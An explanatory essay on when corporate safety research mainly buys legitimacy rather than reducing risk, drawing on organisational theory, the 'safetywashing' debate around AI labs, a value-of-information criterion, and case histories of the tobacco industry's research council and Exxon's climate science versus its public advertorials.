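# When corporate safety research serves legitimacy more than risk reduction

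## What it means for safety research to serve legitimacy or reduce risk

Corporate safety research is research that a company conducts or funds on the harm its products may cause. Cigarette makers have funded studies of disease, oil companies have studied the climate, drug companies run trials of their own medicines, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish papers on how their models could go wrong. Such work can lead a company to redesign a product, add a safeguard or delay a release. It can also persuade outsiders that the company is behaving responsibly, which relieves some of the pressure on it to change. A single study can do both, and outsiders often have trouble telling the two effects apart.

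### Legitimacy and decoupling

Sociologists of organisations use the word "legitimacy" for what a company gains when outsiders think well of its conduct. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines it as a "generalized perception or assumption" that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of the society around it, and most later writers follow this definition. For example, a hospital has legitimacy when patients go there for treatment without first asking for its cure rates.

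The definition concerns only perception, so a company can have more or less legitimacy than its conduct merits. Writers do not always follow this definition. *Legitimacy in the Literature* (2025), a review of research on companies' carbon cuts, found the word used both for how a company is seen and for whether its actions actually conform.

Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, reviewed 1,299 publications and conference papers and shortened the definition of legitimacy to perceived appropriateness. They also distinguished organisations that people take for granted from those that someone has examined and found proper. In their example, shoppers take an old food company for granted, but its standing with state inspectors is less secure because they check it periodically. They quote a 1983 definition of a completely legitimate organisation as "one about which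 no question could be raised". That freedom from questions is worth money to a company with a possibly harmful product, and a visible research programme is one way to get it.

The second concept, decoupling, comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt many departments, policies and programmes because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. These structures then interfere with the work, so the organisation separates the two, keeping the policy for show while making daily decisions without it. For example, a building owner who puts up No Smoking signs but never enforces them has decoupled the rule from what people do in the building, though the signs still protect the owner from a charge of negligence.

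Meyer and Rowan mention safety departments, safety programmes and econometric analyses in the same passage as the signs. The analyses help to justify a firm's plans to investors "though no one may read, understand, or believe them", and let managers show after a failure that they had been prudent. Meyer and Rowan treat research and development similarly. It is a set of actual activities and also a category that society values, so a company can benefit from having a research unit whatever the unit finds. They expected organisations in this position to minimise inspection, since an inspector may find something damaging, and thought that boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies would often go along with this. Their paper is theory with illustrations and does not measure how common any of this is.

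In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell distinguish the gap between policy and practice from a less obvious form of decoupling, the gap between means and ends. In the second form, a company does everything its policy requires, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. For example, a firm might run every test it promised, on schedule, even though the tests measure something with little bearing on the harm. An auditor who checked only for compliance would pass it. Bromley and Powell consider this form more common and more consequential, and they expect it where the link between an activity and its result is hard to see. Research on the safety of a new technology fits that description well.

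### Safetywashing

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes them as firms valued at billions of dollars whose competition could lower safety standards. Their safety research includes testing models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and working on "alignment", which means fitting a model's behaviour to human values. According to a survey cited in *Brainrot* (2026), the labs' alignment work mostly aims to make models helpful, harmless and truthful, a scope the survey's author considers narrow.

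Scholl (2022) proposed the word "safetywashing" in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing, which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. Scholl's example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron's two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. Chevron reportedly spent little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them. Scholl confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist, but took the spending claim from a book hostile to Chevron and warned that it might mislead. As AI safety attracted money and attention, Scholl expected more people to present their AI projects as safer than they were, and pointed to a new company that called its plan to train models to operate other software the "safest path to general intelligence".

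Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. A reader commenting on Scholl's *Safetywashing* recalled hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018. That field also used the related term "ethics-washing", which *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes as treating ethics as a "reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". "Safetywashing" has since spread into technical research. *Safetywashing* by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applies it to gains in general capability that are presented as progress in safety.

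Safety-washing, in its useful sense, means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it does little or nothing to lower risk. The term is harder to apply than to define. *Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists some likely forms, such as setting up a safety team and featuring it in the media while giving it little power, or talking about "safety" while working on things like bias and hateful output. A commenter objected to the second example. Outsiders can measure a firm's carbon emissions, the commenter wrote, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, and a researcher who doubts the more extreme dangers may sincerely regard work on bias as safety work. People could then use the term to attack anyone with a different view of the problem. The post's author largely conceded the point. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to ask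 what a piece of research changes before asking whether it counts as safety research.

### The decision-change criterion

Research reduces risk only if some possible result would change what someone does. This is a standard idea in decision theory, which defines the value of information as the improvement in decisions it makes possible. *Rounding up the usual suspects*, an article on bias in epidemiology, applies the idea to medical studies. It argues that a study has large value if it is likely to change decisions and those changes have large consequences for health or resources. The article adds that studies are often most valuable when the answer is in real doubt beforehand. If nearly everyone already rejects a hypothesis, readers will dismiss a positive result as a fluke and carry on as before.

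A small example shows how the criterion works. A company is about to launch a product that has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaw is there and stays there, the expected harm is 100 units. A fix would cut that to 40. A test is available, and for simplicity it always finds the flaw when there is one. If the company would act on the result, the test is worth

0.10 × (100 − 40) = 6 units of avoided harm.

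A safety test prevents no harm if the company would launch the product unchanged whatever the testers found, or if it would have applied the fix anyway.

| What the company would do | Expected harm without the test | Expected harm with the test | Harm the test avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the flaw if testers find it | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Launch unchanged whatever testers find | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Apply the fix with or without a test | 4 | 4 | 0 |

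The reputational gain can be the same in all three rows. Customers, journalists and regulators see that the company ran a test, but not what it would have done with a bad result. An outsider who thinks the company equally likely to fix the flaw or ignore it should value the test at 3 units, halfway between the first two rows.

The value can also be negative. Suppose the company ignores the result but advertises the test, and the reassurance brings in a fifth more users. Expected harm then rises from 10 to 12 units, so the test's value is -2. *Beware safety-washing* describes both parts of this mechanism: the public gets a false sense of security, and the company has less incentive to do the costly work once it has the credit.

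Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, state the point formally for a firm that uses an AI system and pays people to rate its performance. If the firm cannot make repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, the expected loss from failures is the same however many ratings it buys. The rating programme therefore has a gross value of zero and a net value of minus its cost. They conclude that nobody can judge an evaluation budget separately from the repair budget.

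Zhang and Esposito also show that findings have no value exactly when the best repair is the same under every finding. This is true of a firm that can't repair anything and of one that can repair everything at no cost. When repairs are costly, the firm can use findings to decide which ones are worth making. If it suspects two faults and can fix only one, knowing which is worse is worth the difference in severity between them. These results hold within a model, and the paper's data, from an AI system that conducts job interviews, do not establish that evaluation caused any improvement. Zhang and Esposito do suggest that a backlog of findings waiting for engineers is a sign that repair capacity is scarcer than testing, in which case more testing would add little.

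People who build safety tests for AI give similar advice. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) write that designers should specify which decisions depend on a test before developing it. A lab might be deciding whether to deploy a model, or a government whether to restrict access to one. The designers should then work out who might do harm and how, which of the model's abilities would make the critical difference, and what level of ability counts as dangerous. They should settle that level during the design, because disagreement about it is much more damaging once the scores are in.

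A lot of the information organisations collect would fail the criterion. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarises a paper by the organisation theorists Martha Feldman and James March, who observed that people in organisations "ask for reports and do not read them." Part of their explanation is that gathering information signals competence. It makes a decision look rational even if nobody consulted the information.

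The word "someone" in the criterion matters as well, because the person who acts need not work for the company that did the research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on safety promises they had made to the US government. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, earned a point for advancing safety research with a benchmark called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It earned none for reporting safety evaluations, because the scorers found no evidence of any for Donovan, its own product. The benchmark may still reduce risk if other developers change their models in response to it. It would do so through their decisions, and it says little about how carefully Scale AI handles Donovan. (Evaluations that the company never published would not have shown up in the scoring.)

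A harder problem is that the criterion depends on what a company would have done if its results had been different. A company that tested a product, found no problems and launched it may have been fully prepared to stop if it had found any. Outsiders have to infer whether it was from other evidence, such as written commitments made in advance and how the company handled earlier bad news. Basic research is even harder to judge, because the decision it eventually changes may be made ten years later at another company.

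### Motive and effect

The distinction depends on what research changes, not on why a company pays for it or a scientist does it. Research is legitimacy-oriented when its main effect is on how outsiders see the company, even if everyone involved meant well. It is risk-reducing when its results change a design, a safeguard, a release or a rule so that expected harm falls.

Honest researchers can easily produce work that serves legitimacy more than risk reduction. A scientist at an AI lab might develop a sound method for detecting when a model deceives its users. If the product team never applies it, and the recruitment and press offices cite it for years, the method has mostly served the company's image, though the scientist has done nothing wrong and the paper may be excellent.

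Safety research done for legitimacy can also reduce risk. A company may hire a safety team because investors and regulators expect one, and the team may then find a real fault that engineers fix. Scholl makes the same point about hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. Hotels save on laundry and look green, but some of the people who put up the signs surely care about the environment, and the net environmental effect is probably mildly positive. Meyer and Rowan went further, arguing that the confidence and good faith surrounding ceremonial structures are not fraudulent, and that staff who commit themselves to the façade also commit themselves to making things work behind it.

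It is better to classify research by its effect than by its motive, because people at risk care about the effect and because motives are mixed and mostly hidden. Motives still help predict what a company will do. Scholl suspects that Chevron might care less about butterflies if environmental regulations were less expensive. Similarly, a company that funds safety research for its reputation has reason to stop when outsiders lose interest or when a finding threatens that reputation.

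### Where influence can enter

A company can shape safety research at five points between the first idea and the final decision, without falsifying anything.

- Choice of question: the funder decides which possible harms get a study and which get none.
- Design: whoever sets up the study picks the comparison, the measure and the pass mark, and *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI systems, warns that a company could pick a margin that favours approval unless it declares its decision rule before reading the results.
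- Publication: the company may release a finding in full, edit it, delay it or keep it in a drawer.
- Promotion: press officers and lobbyists choose which published findings to put in front of journalists, customers and lawmakers.
- Use in decisions: managers change the product or the launch date because of a finding, or they go ahead as planned.

Early interference is the hardest to detect, because if nobody commissions a study, there is no paper to criticise. When the company itself makes the decision, only the last stage directly affects expected harm, and that stage usually takes place in meetings that outsiders do not attend.

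## Tobacco: an industry that funded research to keep a question open

Outsiders know more about how the tobacco industry works internally than they do about most industries, because lawsuits in the 1990s forced US cigarette makers to hand over millions of pages of memos, letters and minutes. Health researchers have been reading them ever since. Many of the documents concern a joint research programme on which the companies spent over $300 million in more than forty years.

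### The Frank Statement

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article titled "Cancer by the Carton". The next year doctors at a New York cancer hospital reported that painting mice with cigarette tar gave them malignant tumours. According to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), which relies largely on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, the heads of six tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and at a meeting in December 1953 they agreed to "fight science with science". John Hill, who ran the firm, convinced them that supporting research would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024).

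"A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", the companies' advertisement, ran in hundreds of American newspapers on 4 January 1954. It announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, a new body that would pay for independent research on smoking and health. Its founders were seven cigarette makers and seven other tobacco businesses, such as growers' and warehouse associations. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

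The sugar industry had set up its own research foundation in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954. Hockett worked under Clarence Cook Little, a prominent cancer geneticist and former president of the University of Michigan.

### Grants and special projects

The Council gave grants to scientists at universities and hospitals and never had its own laboratory. A scientific advisory board of outside researchers ranked the applications. The fullest account from the industry's side is *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D.* (McAllister, 2005), the testimony of a biochemist who worked at the Council from 1983 to 2004. McAllister counted 1,335 grants to about 1,200 scientists, total spending of about $317 million and at least 6,400 resulting publications.

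By most accounts, the advisory board was free to choose which research to fund. Board members said in *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (Science, 1996) that the companies had never interfered. One member, the cancer virologist Peter Vogt, thought the board's reviewing was as clean as any at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research.

Most of the grants, however, had little obvious connection to the health effects of smoking. They funded research on cancer genes, cell receptors and the immune system. McAllister considered this research relevant because it helped explain diseases that smokers get. The Council also spent about $12 million on contracts with a single laboratory, whose work included large smoke-inhalation experiments on animals. But the Council's remit excluded research on product development, which would have been the most direct way to turn findings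 into a less harmful cigarette.

A smaller stream of money, about $18 million between 1966 and 1991, paid for 139 "special projects". The tobacco companies and their lawyers picked these projects without going through the advisory board, and the Council forwarded the money. *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero's review of studies of the internal documents, reports that the lawyers also helped to design the research and spread the results.

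H. Lee Sarokin, a federal judge who read some of the papers for a smoker's lawsuit, found in a 1992 opinion that the ordinary grants were "generally unrelated to the core health issues" and the special projects were "directly relevant to the hazards of smoking". He concluded that the companies gave the sensitive work to lawyers so that they could claim attorney-client privilege if the results were bad. That privilege protects a client's dealings with a lawyer from disclosure.

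The scientists may not have known any of this. The epidemiologist Theodor Sterling received more special-project money than anyone else, $5.8 million between 1968 and 1990, and published critical reviews of the statistics on smoking and disease. He told *Science* that the work had been entirely independent and that until recently he had "no idea" of the lawyers' part in it.

### What the companies wrote in private

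People inside the industry described the purpose of the research in much the same way for decades. Hill & Knowlton, which ran the Council for its first few years, wrote in a 1954 memo that the underlying purpose of any activity at that stage should be "reassurance of the public". In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the industry's trade association, described a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch reproduces the memo from a later court opinion. In 1978 Ernest Pepples, the chief lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote that "originally, CTR was organized as a public relations effort". He then listed uses it had acquired since, such as finding scientists who might testify in lawsuits or before legislators.

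The defence had replies to some of the documents. In a 1980 letter to a colleague at Lorillard, a Dr Seligman of Philip Morris listed "subjects to be avoided", among them attempts to relate human disease to smoking. McAllister could find no sign that the Council received the letter, and named several grants on that subject from later years. McAllister acknowledged that lawyers had reviewed some ordinary grant applications for several years from 1978, but described this as a check that the work fell within the Council's legal powers. This is decent evidence of how the advisory board behaved, but much weaker evidence of why the companies kept paying.

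To settle lawsuits by US states, the companies agreed to dissolve the Council in 1998, and the last grant money went out in March 1999. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, a federal judge, Kessler (2006), ruled that the companies had devised and carried out a scheme to defraud smokers and potential smokers. The Council was also a defendant, as CNN Money (2006) reported. Kessler was especially critical of the industry's lawyers, who "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake" (quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*). The ruling also barred the companies from re-creating the Council or its sister bodies in form or function, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* (2023).

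### Distraction research

Some of the money went to research on causes of disease other than tobacco. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science*, a reference page from researchers at the University of Bath, mentions studies of hormones and nutrition as causes of cancer. Law firms working for the companies paid for studies of genetic factors in lung disease and of how stress and low-protein diets affect health.

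Distraction research of this kind can be sound, and cancer has many causes that ought to be studied. The funder benefits from the overall mix of studies, because tobacco looks less important in a long list of causes, and a lawyer defending a cigarette maker against a dying smoker can suggest more alternative causes to the jury.

The best figures come from the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three tobacco companies founded in 1988, when second-hand smoke had become a threat to sales. Like the Council, it had two ways of choosing projects. Bero reports how they differed between 1989 and 1993:

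| Who reviewed the projects | Amount awarded | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scientists | $11.2 million | 70% on indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke |
| A board of tobacco executives | $4.0 million | Almost two-thirds on second-hand smoke |

Most of the projects that the executives approved measured people's exposure rather than health effects. This suited the industry's claim that non-smokers breathe in too little smoke to be harmed. Witnesses cited one of the Center's studies to several government agencies as evidence against smoking restrictions, and a congressional subcommittee later found that the study contained altered and fabricated data. Most of the pattern did not require such fraud. A reader of any single paper on, say, dirty air filters would have seen nothing wrong with it, because the bias shows only when someone looks at all the projects together and at who chose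 them.

### Reviews of passive smoking

By 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had both concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease. Review articles, which summarise existing studies for doctors and officials, continued to disagree. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) tried to explain the disagreement. It examined 106 reviews published from 1980 on, recording what each one concluded and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

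| Authors | Reviews | Found passive smoking not harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With industry ties | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| Without industry ties | 75 | 10 | 13% |
| All | 106 | 39 | 37% |

Barnes and Bero then ran a regression to see whether something else about the articles could explain the gap. They controlled for each review's quality, peer-review status, diseases covered and publication year. Industry affiliation was the only factor associated with the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4. In her later chapter, Bero describes this as "about 90 times more likely", which is easy to misread because an odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. The odds of finding no harm were roughly 29 to 2 for authors with industry ties and 10 to 65 for those without, which means authors with ties were about seven times as likely to find no harm.

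The sample was small for this kind of analysis. The 95% confidence interval for affiliation runs from 16 to 477, so the effect was large but its size is uncertain. The interval for article quality runs from less than 0.1 to 67.5, so the study could easily have missed an effect of quality. A comparison of this kind also cannot show whether the money changed what authors concluded or the companies sought out people who already doubted the harm (a form of industrial selection), though a health official who read the reviews would have been misled either way.

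The tobacco industry also used conference proceedings as an outlet. Of 11 symposia on passive smoking that led to publications between 1965 and 1993, tobacco interests sponsored six, and none of the 11 had peer review. Bero and colleagues found that 46% of the symposium articles agreed with the industry that tobacco is not harmful, compared with 20% of a random sample of journal articles on passive smoking. *Tobacco in Australia* cites a 2017 review of tobacco papers in one toxicology journal, which found that 76% of the papers by industry-affiliated authors drew conclusions favourable to the industry and none drew unfavourable ones.

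### How genuine studies can mislead

In 1954 the industry's new committee sent a pamphlet on the "cigarette controversy" to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers. The pamphlet emphasised research that suited the industry and questioned the rest. Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to find out how much a campaign like this could achieve if every study it cited were genuine.

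Scientists in the model choose between two actions. They know that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds 55% of the time in the version used here, but the scientists know only that its rate is slightly above or slightly below A's. In the tobacco case, believing that B is better represents believing that smoking is harmful. In each round, the scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times and share the results with their neighbours in a network. All the scientists then update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence.

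Policy-makers do no tests. They listen to some of the scientists and begin as sceptics, giving B a 25% chance on average. A propagandist looks through all the scientists' results and sends the policy-makers only those that favour A. In many runs, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policy-makers became almost certain of the opposite.

Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war. On average, each round multiplies a policy-maker's belief in B by two factors, one above 1 for what the scientists report and one below 1 for what the propagandist passes on. If the product is below 1, belief in the truth keeps falling for as long as the debate lasts. A long debate can help scientists avoid settling on a mistake, but in this case it also moves policy-makers further from the truth.

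The propagandist depends on studies that reach the wrong result by chance, which is much more common in small studies. The table compares two ways of dividing 1,000 trials when the true success rate is 55%. It uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in a fixed number of trials.

| | 100 studies of 10 trials | 10 studies of 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
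| Chance that a study fails to show B's advantage (half successes or fewer) | 49.6% | 18.3% |
| Chance that a study points the wrong way (under half) | 26.2% | 13.5% |
| Expected number of studies pointing the wrong way | 26 | 1.3 |
| Average success rate in those studies | 35% | 47% |

All 1,000 trials together would show about 550 successes, a good reason to prefer B, but someone who saw only the 26 unfavourable small studies would conclude that B works about a third of the time. If the studies were large, the propagandist would have only one or two unfavourable ones to show, and those would look like near-ties.

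A policy-maker might think B's true success rate is either 55% or 45%, give the higher rate a 25% chance, and then receive a study with four successes in ten trials. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the higher rate by (0.45 ÷ 0.55)², or about 0.67, which lowers its probability to 18%. After four such studies, it is about 6%.

A company can go further by running its own studies and leaving the unwelcome ones unpublished. In the extreme case, it runs 1,000 studies of one trial each and publishes only the 450 or so failures, so B seems never to work. Weatherall and colleagues found that such a company always does best with the smallest studies that others will accept.

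Policy-makers in the model did better when they listened to a larger share of the scientists. Adding scientists did not help if each policy-maker still heard from the same number, since the extra studies mainly gave the propagandist more to choose from. Journalists who tried to be balanced by sharing one result from each side every round also unintentionally helped the propagandist, because policy-makers then took longer to accept the truth.

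The model is limited because its policy-makers take the propagandist's studies at face value, whereas a reader who knew how the propagandist had picked them would discount them heavily. It also shows only that selective sharing could have misled the public. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and the industry gave a lot of money to politicians, so policy might have moved slowly anyway.

The mechanism probably fits passive smoking better than smoking itself, because the model's propagandist does best when the true effect is small and chance hides it more often. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over. A large European study put the increase for non-smokers married to smokers at 16%, and effects of that size are easy to miss in a modest sample. Philip Morris seems to have understood this. In the 1990s it lobbied European officials for rules that would have required them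 to disregard any finding of less than a doubled risk, which would have excluded nearly all the evidence on passive smoking and lung cancer.

### Why good science helped the companies

Some of the Council's money paid for excellent research. The Council supported Harold Varmus's work on cancer genes from 1984 to 1986, and he later won a Nobel Prize and became director of the National Institutes of Health. Another grantee, Eric Tang, helped work out how a chemical in cigarette smoke disables a gene that protects the body against tumours. The Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking cited 38 publications from the programme, and McAllister counted about 450 citations in later reports up to 1994. So some of this research probably reduced risk, through the decisions of governments and smokers.

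The quality of the work made it more useful for public relations, because respected scientists lent the Council their reputations, often without noticing. Kenneth Warner, a health economist, called this "innocence by association" in an interview with Science. When the Council's president, James Glenn, testified to Congress in 1994, he named half a dozen eminent institutions it had funded and three grantees who later won Nobel Prizes. One of the three, Baruj Benacerraf, said there was no evidence that he had ever personally received the Council's money.

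A committee at Massachusetts General Hospital reached much the same view as Warner that year. By then, tobacco companies had named grantees and their institutions when defending lawsuits over smokers' deaths. The committee found that the Council had exploited the researchers' reputations "without interfering directly" in their work, and the hospital stopped its staff from taking the money.

The advisory board's freedom also posed fairly little risk to the companies, because a study of cell receptors was unlikely to produce a headline about cigarettes, whatever it found. The Council was less tolerant when a grantee came close to the central question. In 1979 Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist, published results from a Council-funded study showing more heart disease in smokers than in non-smokers. The Council issued a press release stating that Friedman had not suggested cause and effect. Friedman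 thought the release was inappropriate for a supposedly unbiased funder.

Basic research has no natural end, so the companies could always point to open questions. In the same 1994 testimony, forty years after the Frank Statement, Glenn said that in his personal view nobody had been able to show that smoking in itself causes any disease. In 1990, a fifth-grade class in New York wrote to RJ Reynolds, the maker of Camel cigarettes, about the dangers of smoking. The company told their principal that the industry had set up the Council in a sincere attempt to find out what harm smoking might do, and that only "much more scientific work" could settle the matter.

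## Oil and gas: accurate internal climate science and favourable public research

Unlike the Council for Tobacco Research, which spent most of its money on work that avoided the subject of cigarettes, Exxon's scientists studied the central question about their company's product, whether burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. Their answer was about right, and they published much of this work in scientific journals. But the company later told newspaper readers that the science was unsettled.

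### What Exxon's scientists told their managers

In 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. He presented a graph by an outside climate scientist that showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. According to an internal study in 1979, the "most widely held theory" was that the trend in fossil fuel use would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". The study also reported great uncertainty in the models.

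*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) reports that Exxon's research arm ran three large climate projects from about 1979 to 1982, then ended them amid budget cuts. Its scientists continued to model the climate, often with academic co-authors. They used energy balance models, simple simulations that calculate the Earth's temperature from the heat it absorbs and gives off. A 1985 version included the oceans, which store heat and so delay warming.

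A 1982 briefing, marked as proprietary, circulated widely among Exxon's managers. It estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise the average temperature by 1.3 to 3.1°C. It mentioned "potentially catastrophic events", such as a melting Antarctic ice sheet that would flood Florida and Washington. It also said there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the Earth was warming, and that big changes in energy use would be premature.

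### Scoring the projections

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked these forecasts against the temperatures that followed. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications and found 16 temperature projections, dated 1977 to 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of them with models they built or ran themselves, and took the other four from outside sources.

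The study compared each projection with observations in two ways. The first was warming per decade. The second was warming relative to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, which is fairer to a modeller who understood the climate but guessed wrong about future emissions. For carbon dioxide, the extra heat in watts per square metre is

5.35 × ln(new concentration ÷ old concentration).

A rise in carbon dioxide from 340 to 410 parts per million, roughly the change between 1982 and 2019, adds about 1.0 watt per square metre, and a doubling adds 3.7. If a model shows 0.6°C of warming over that period, the implied warming for a doubling is about 3.7 × 0.6 ÷ 1.0 = 2.2°C. Researchers can do the same calculation with the observed temperature record.

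Supran and colleagues called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Some of the 16 projections were high and low versions of the same forecast, so they also counted by graph or table, which gave a total of 12.

| Measure | Consistent, out of 16 projections | Consistent, out of 12 graphs and tables |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 10 (63%) | 10 (83%) |
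| Warming relative to extra heat | 12 (75%) | 9 (75%) |

A forecast with a wide margin of error can pass this test easily, so the study also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and anything below zero is worse than predicting no warming. The average score for warming per decade was 67%, or 72% for the company's own models. The best projection, from 1985, scored 99%. The earliest, which Black had taken from an outside source, predicted too much warming and scored below zero. By comparison, the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

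Exxon's projections showed an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections from the same era. The company therefore knew about as much as outside scientists did and had no secret forecast far ahead of theirs. Half of Exxon's 16 projections appeared in peer-reviewed publications.

### Memos, papers and newspaper advertisements

For almost thirty years, Mobil bought space every Thursday on the opinion page of *The New York Times* for "advertorials", which are advertisements written like opinion columns. Supran and Oreskes compared 36 advertorials on climate change with 151 other documents from Mobil, Exxon and ExxonMobil, the company formed by their 1999 merger. They recorded whether each document presented global warming as real and caused by humans. One of them classified every document, the other classified a random sample, and they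 agreed on 89% of the sample.

| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed doubt. In 1997, before governments met in Kyoto to agree on emission cuts, Mobil wrote that the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". An advertorial in 2000 used a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the Atlantic, to suggest that recent warming might be natural. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had collected the data, called this "very misleading". The advertorials had a potential readership of millions, while the median peer-reviewed paper had 21 citations.

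The 80% figure for internal documents depends on how early doubts are treated. Supran and Oreskes excused doubt about whether the world was warming in documents up to 1990, and doubt about the human role up to 1995. They say the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) first reached each conclusion in those years. Without this allowance, only 3 of 18 internal documents plainly acknowledged human-caused warming, while 11 were mixed and 4 expressed doubt.

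The allowance is reasonable, since outside scientists had similar doubts at the time. However, all but two of the internal documents predate the panel's 1990 report, while nine of the advertorials expressing doubt appeared in 1997. The documents are therefore fairly weak evidence of what managers believed by 1997. The peer-reviewed papers are better evidence, because company scientists published them in the same years as advertorials that contradicted them.

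Chief executives also personally expressed doubt. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, said nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, because the models were "not that good". In 1982 Exxon had projected a difference of 1.3°C.

### ExxonMobil's reply

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a critique of the 2017 study in the same journal in 2020. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, his main objections were that the study compared Mobil's advertorials with Exxon's documents, although the two were separate companies until 1999, and that it used only a small share of Mobil's advertorials, from a collection made by Greenpeace, which campaigns against ExxonMobil. Swarup cited a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf, an academic at Cleveland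 State University. In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), Supran and Oreskes pointed out that the company had paid Neuendorf to write the review for use in its defence against lawsuits.

The objection about Mobil has some merit, because a company does not mislead anyone by disagreeing with a competitor's scientists. Supran and Oreskes answered it with new evidence in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020). They and their assistants screened 1,448 advertisements, most of them irrelevant to climate change. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, 28 (72%) expressed doubt, compared with 81% in the first study. ExxonMobil published 16 of the 39 after the merger, and 12 of those expressed doubt. This sample is small, but it comes from a single company whose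 own scientists were writing the papers.

They also showed that Mobil knew about the science. A 1983 Mobil report described how a doubling of carbon dioxide might melt Arctic ice and flood coastal cities, though it stressed the uncertainty. It also warned that public concern could lead to "restrictions on fossil fuel and land use".

ExxonMobil rejected the 2023 study of its projections too. A spokesman, Todd Spitler, told Scientific American that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that its research had led to nearly 150 papers. He said that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". His account of the research fits the evidence well, and Supran and Oreskes had themselves concluded that the company did not suppress climate science. But his account doesn't explain why the advertorials differed so much from the papers.

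Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in those companies. A Rockefeller charity helped pay for their first study, and ExxonMobil has complained about such funding. However, readers can check the study's classifications because its supplement quotes the passages behind them, and Supran and Oreskes say the company has not disputed any of the classifications.

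### What the research changed

Exxon's managers saw uses for the research beyond learning about the climate. A 1978 memo asking for "a credible scientific team" said the work would have "great public relations value". A 1982 letter said it gave Exxon "the credentials required to speak with authority in this area", and the company later cited those credentials to government officials. Mobil had similar reasons for giving Columbia University $25,000 a year for ocean and climate modelling in the early 1990s. Its budget proposal said the grant would help Mobil take part in the debate on regulation and get to know some of the key experts, which was "far more valuable to Mobil than merely reading papers".

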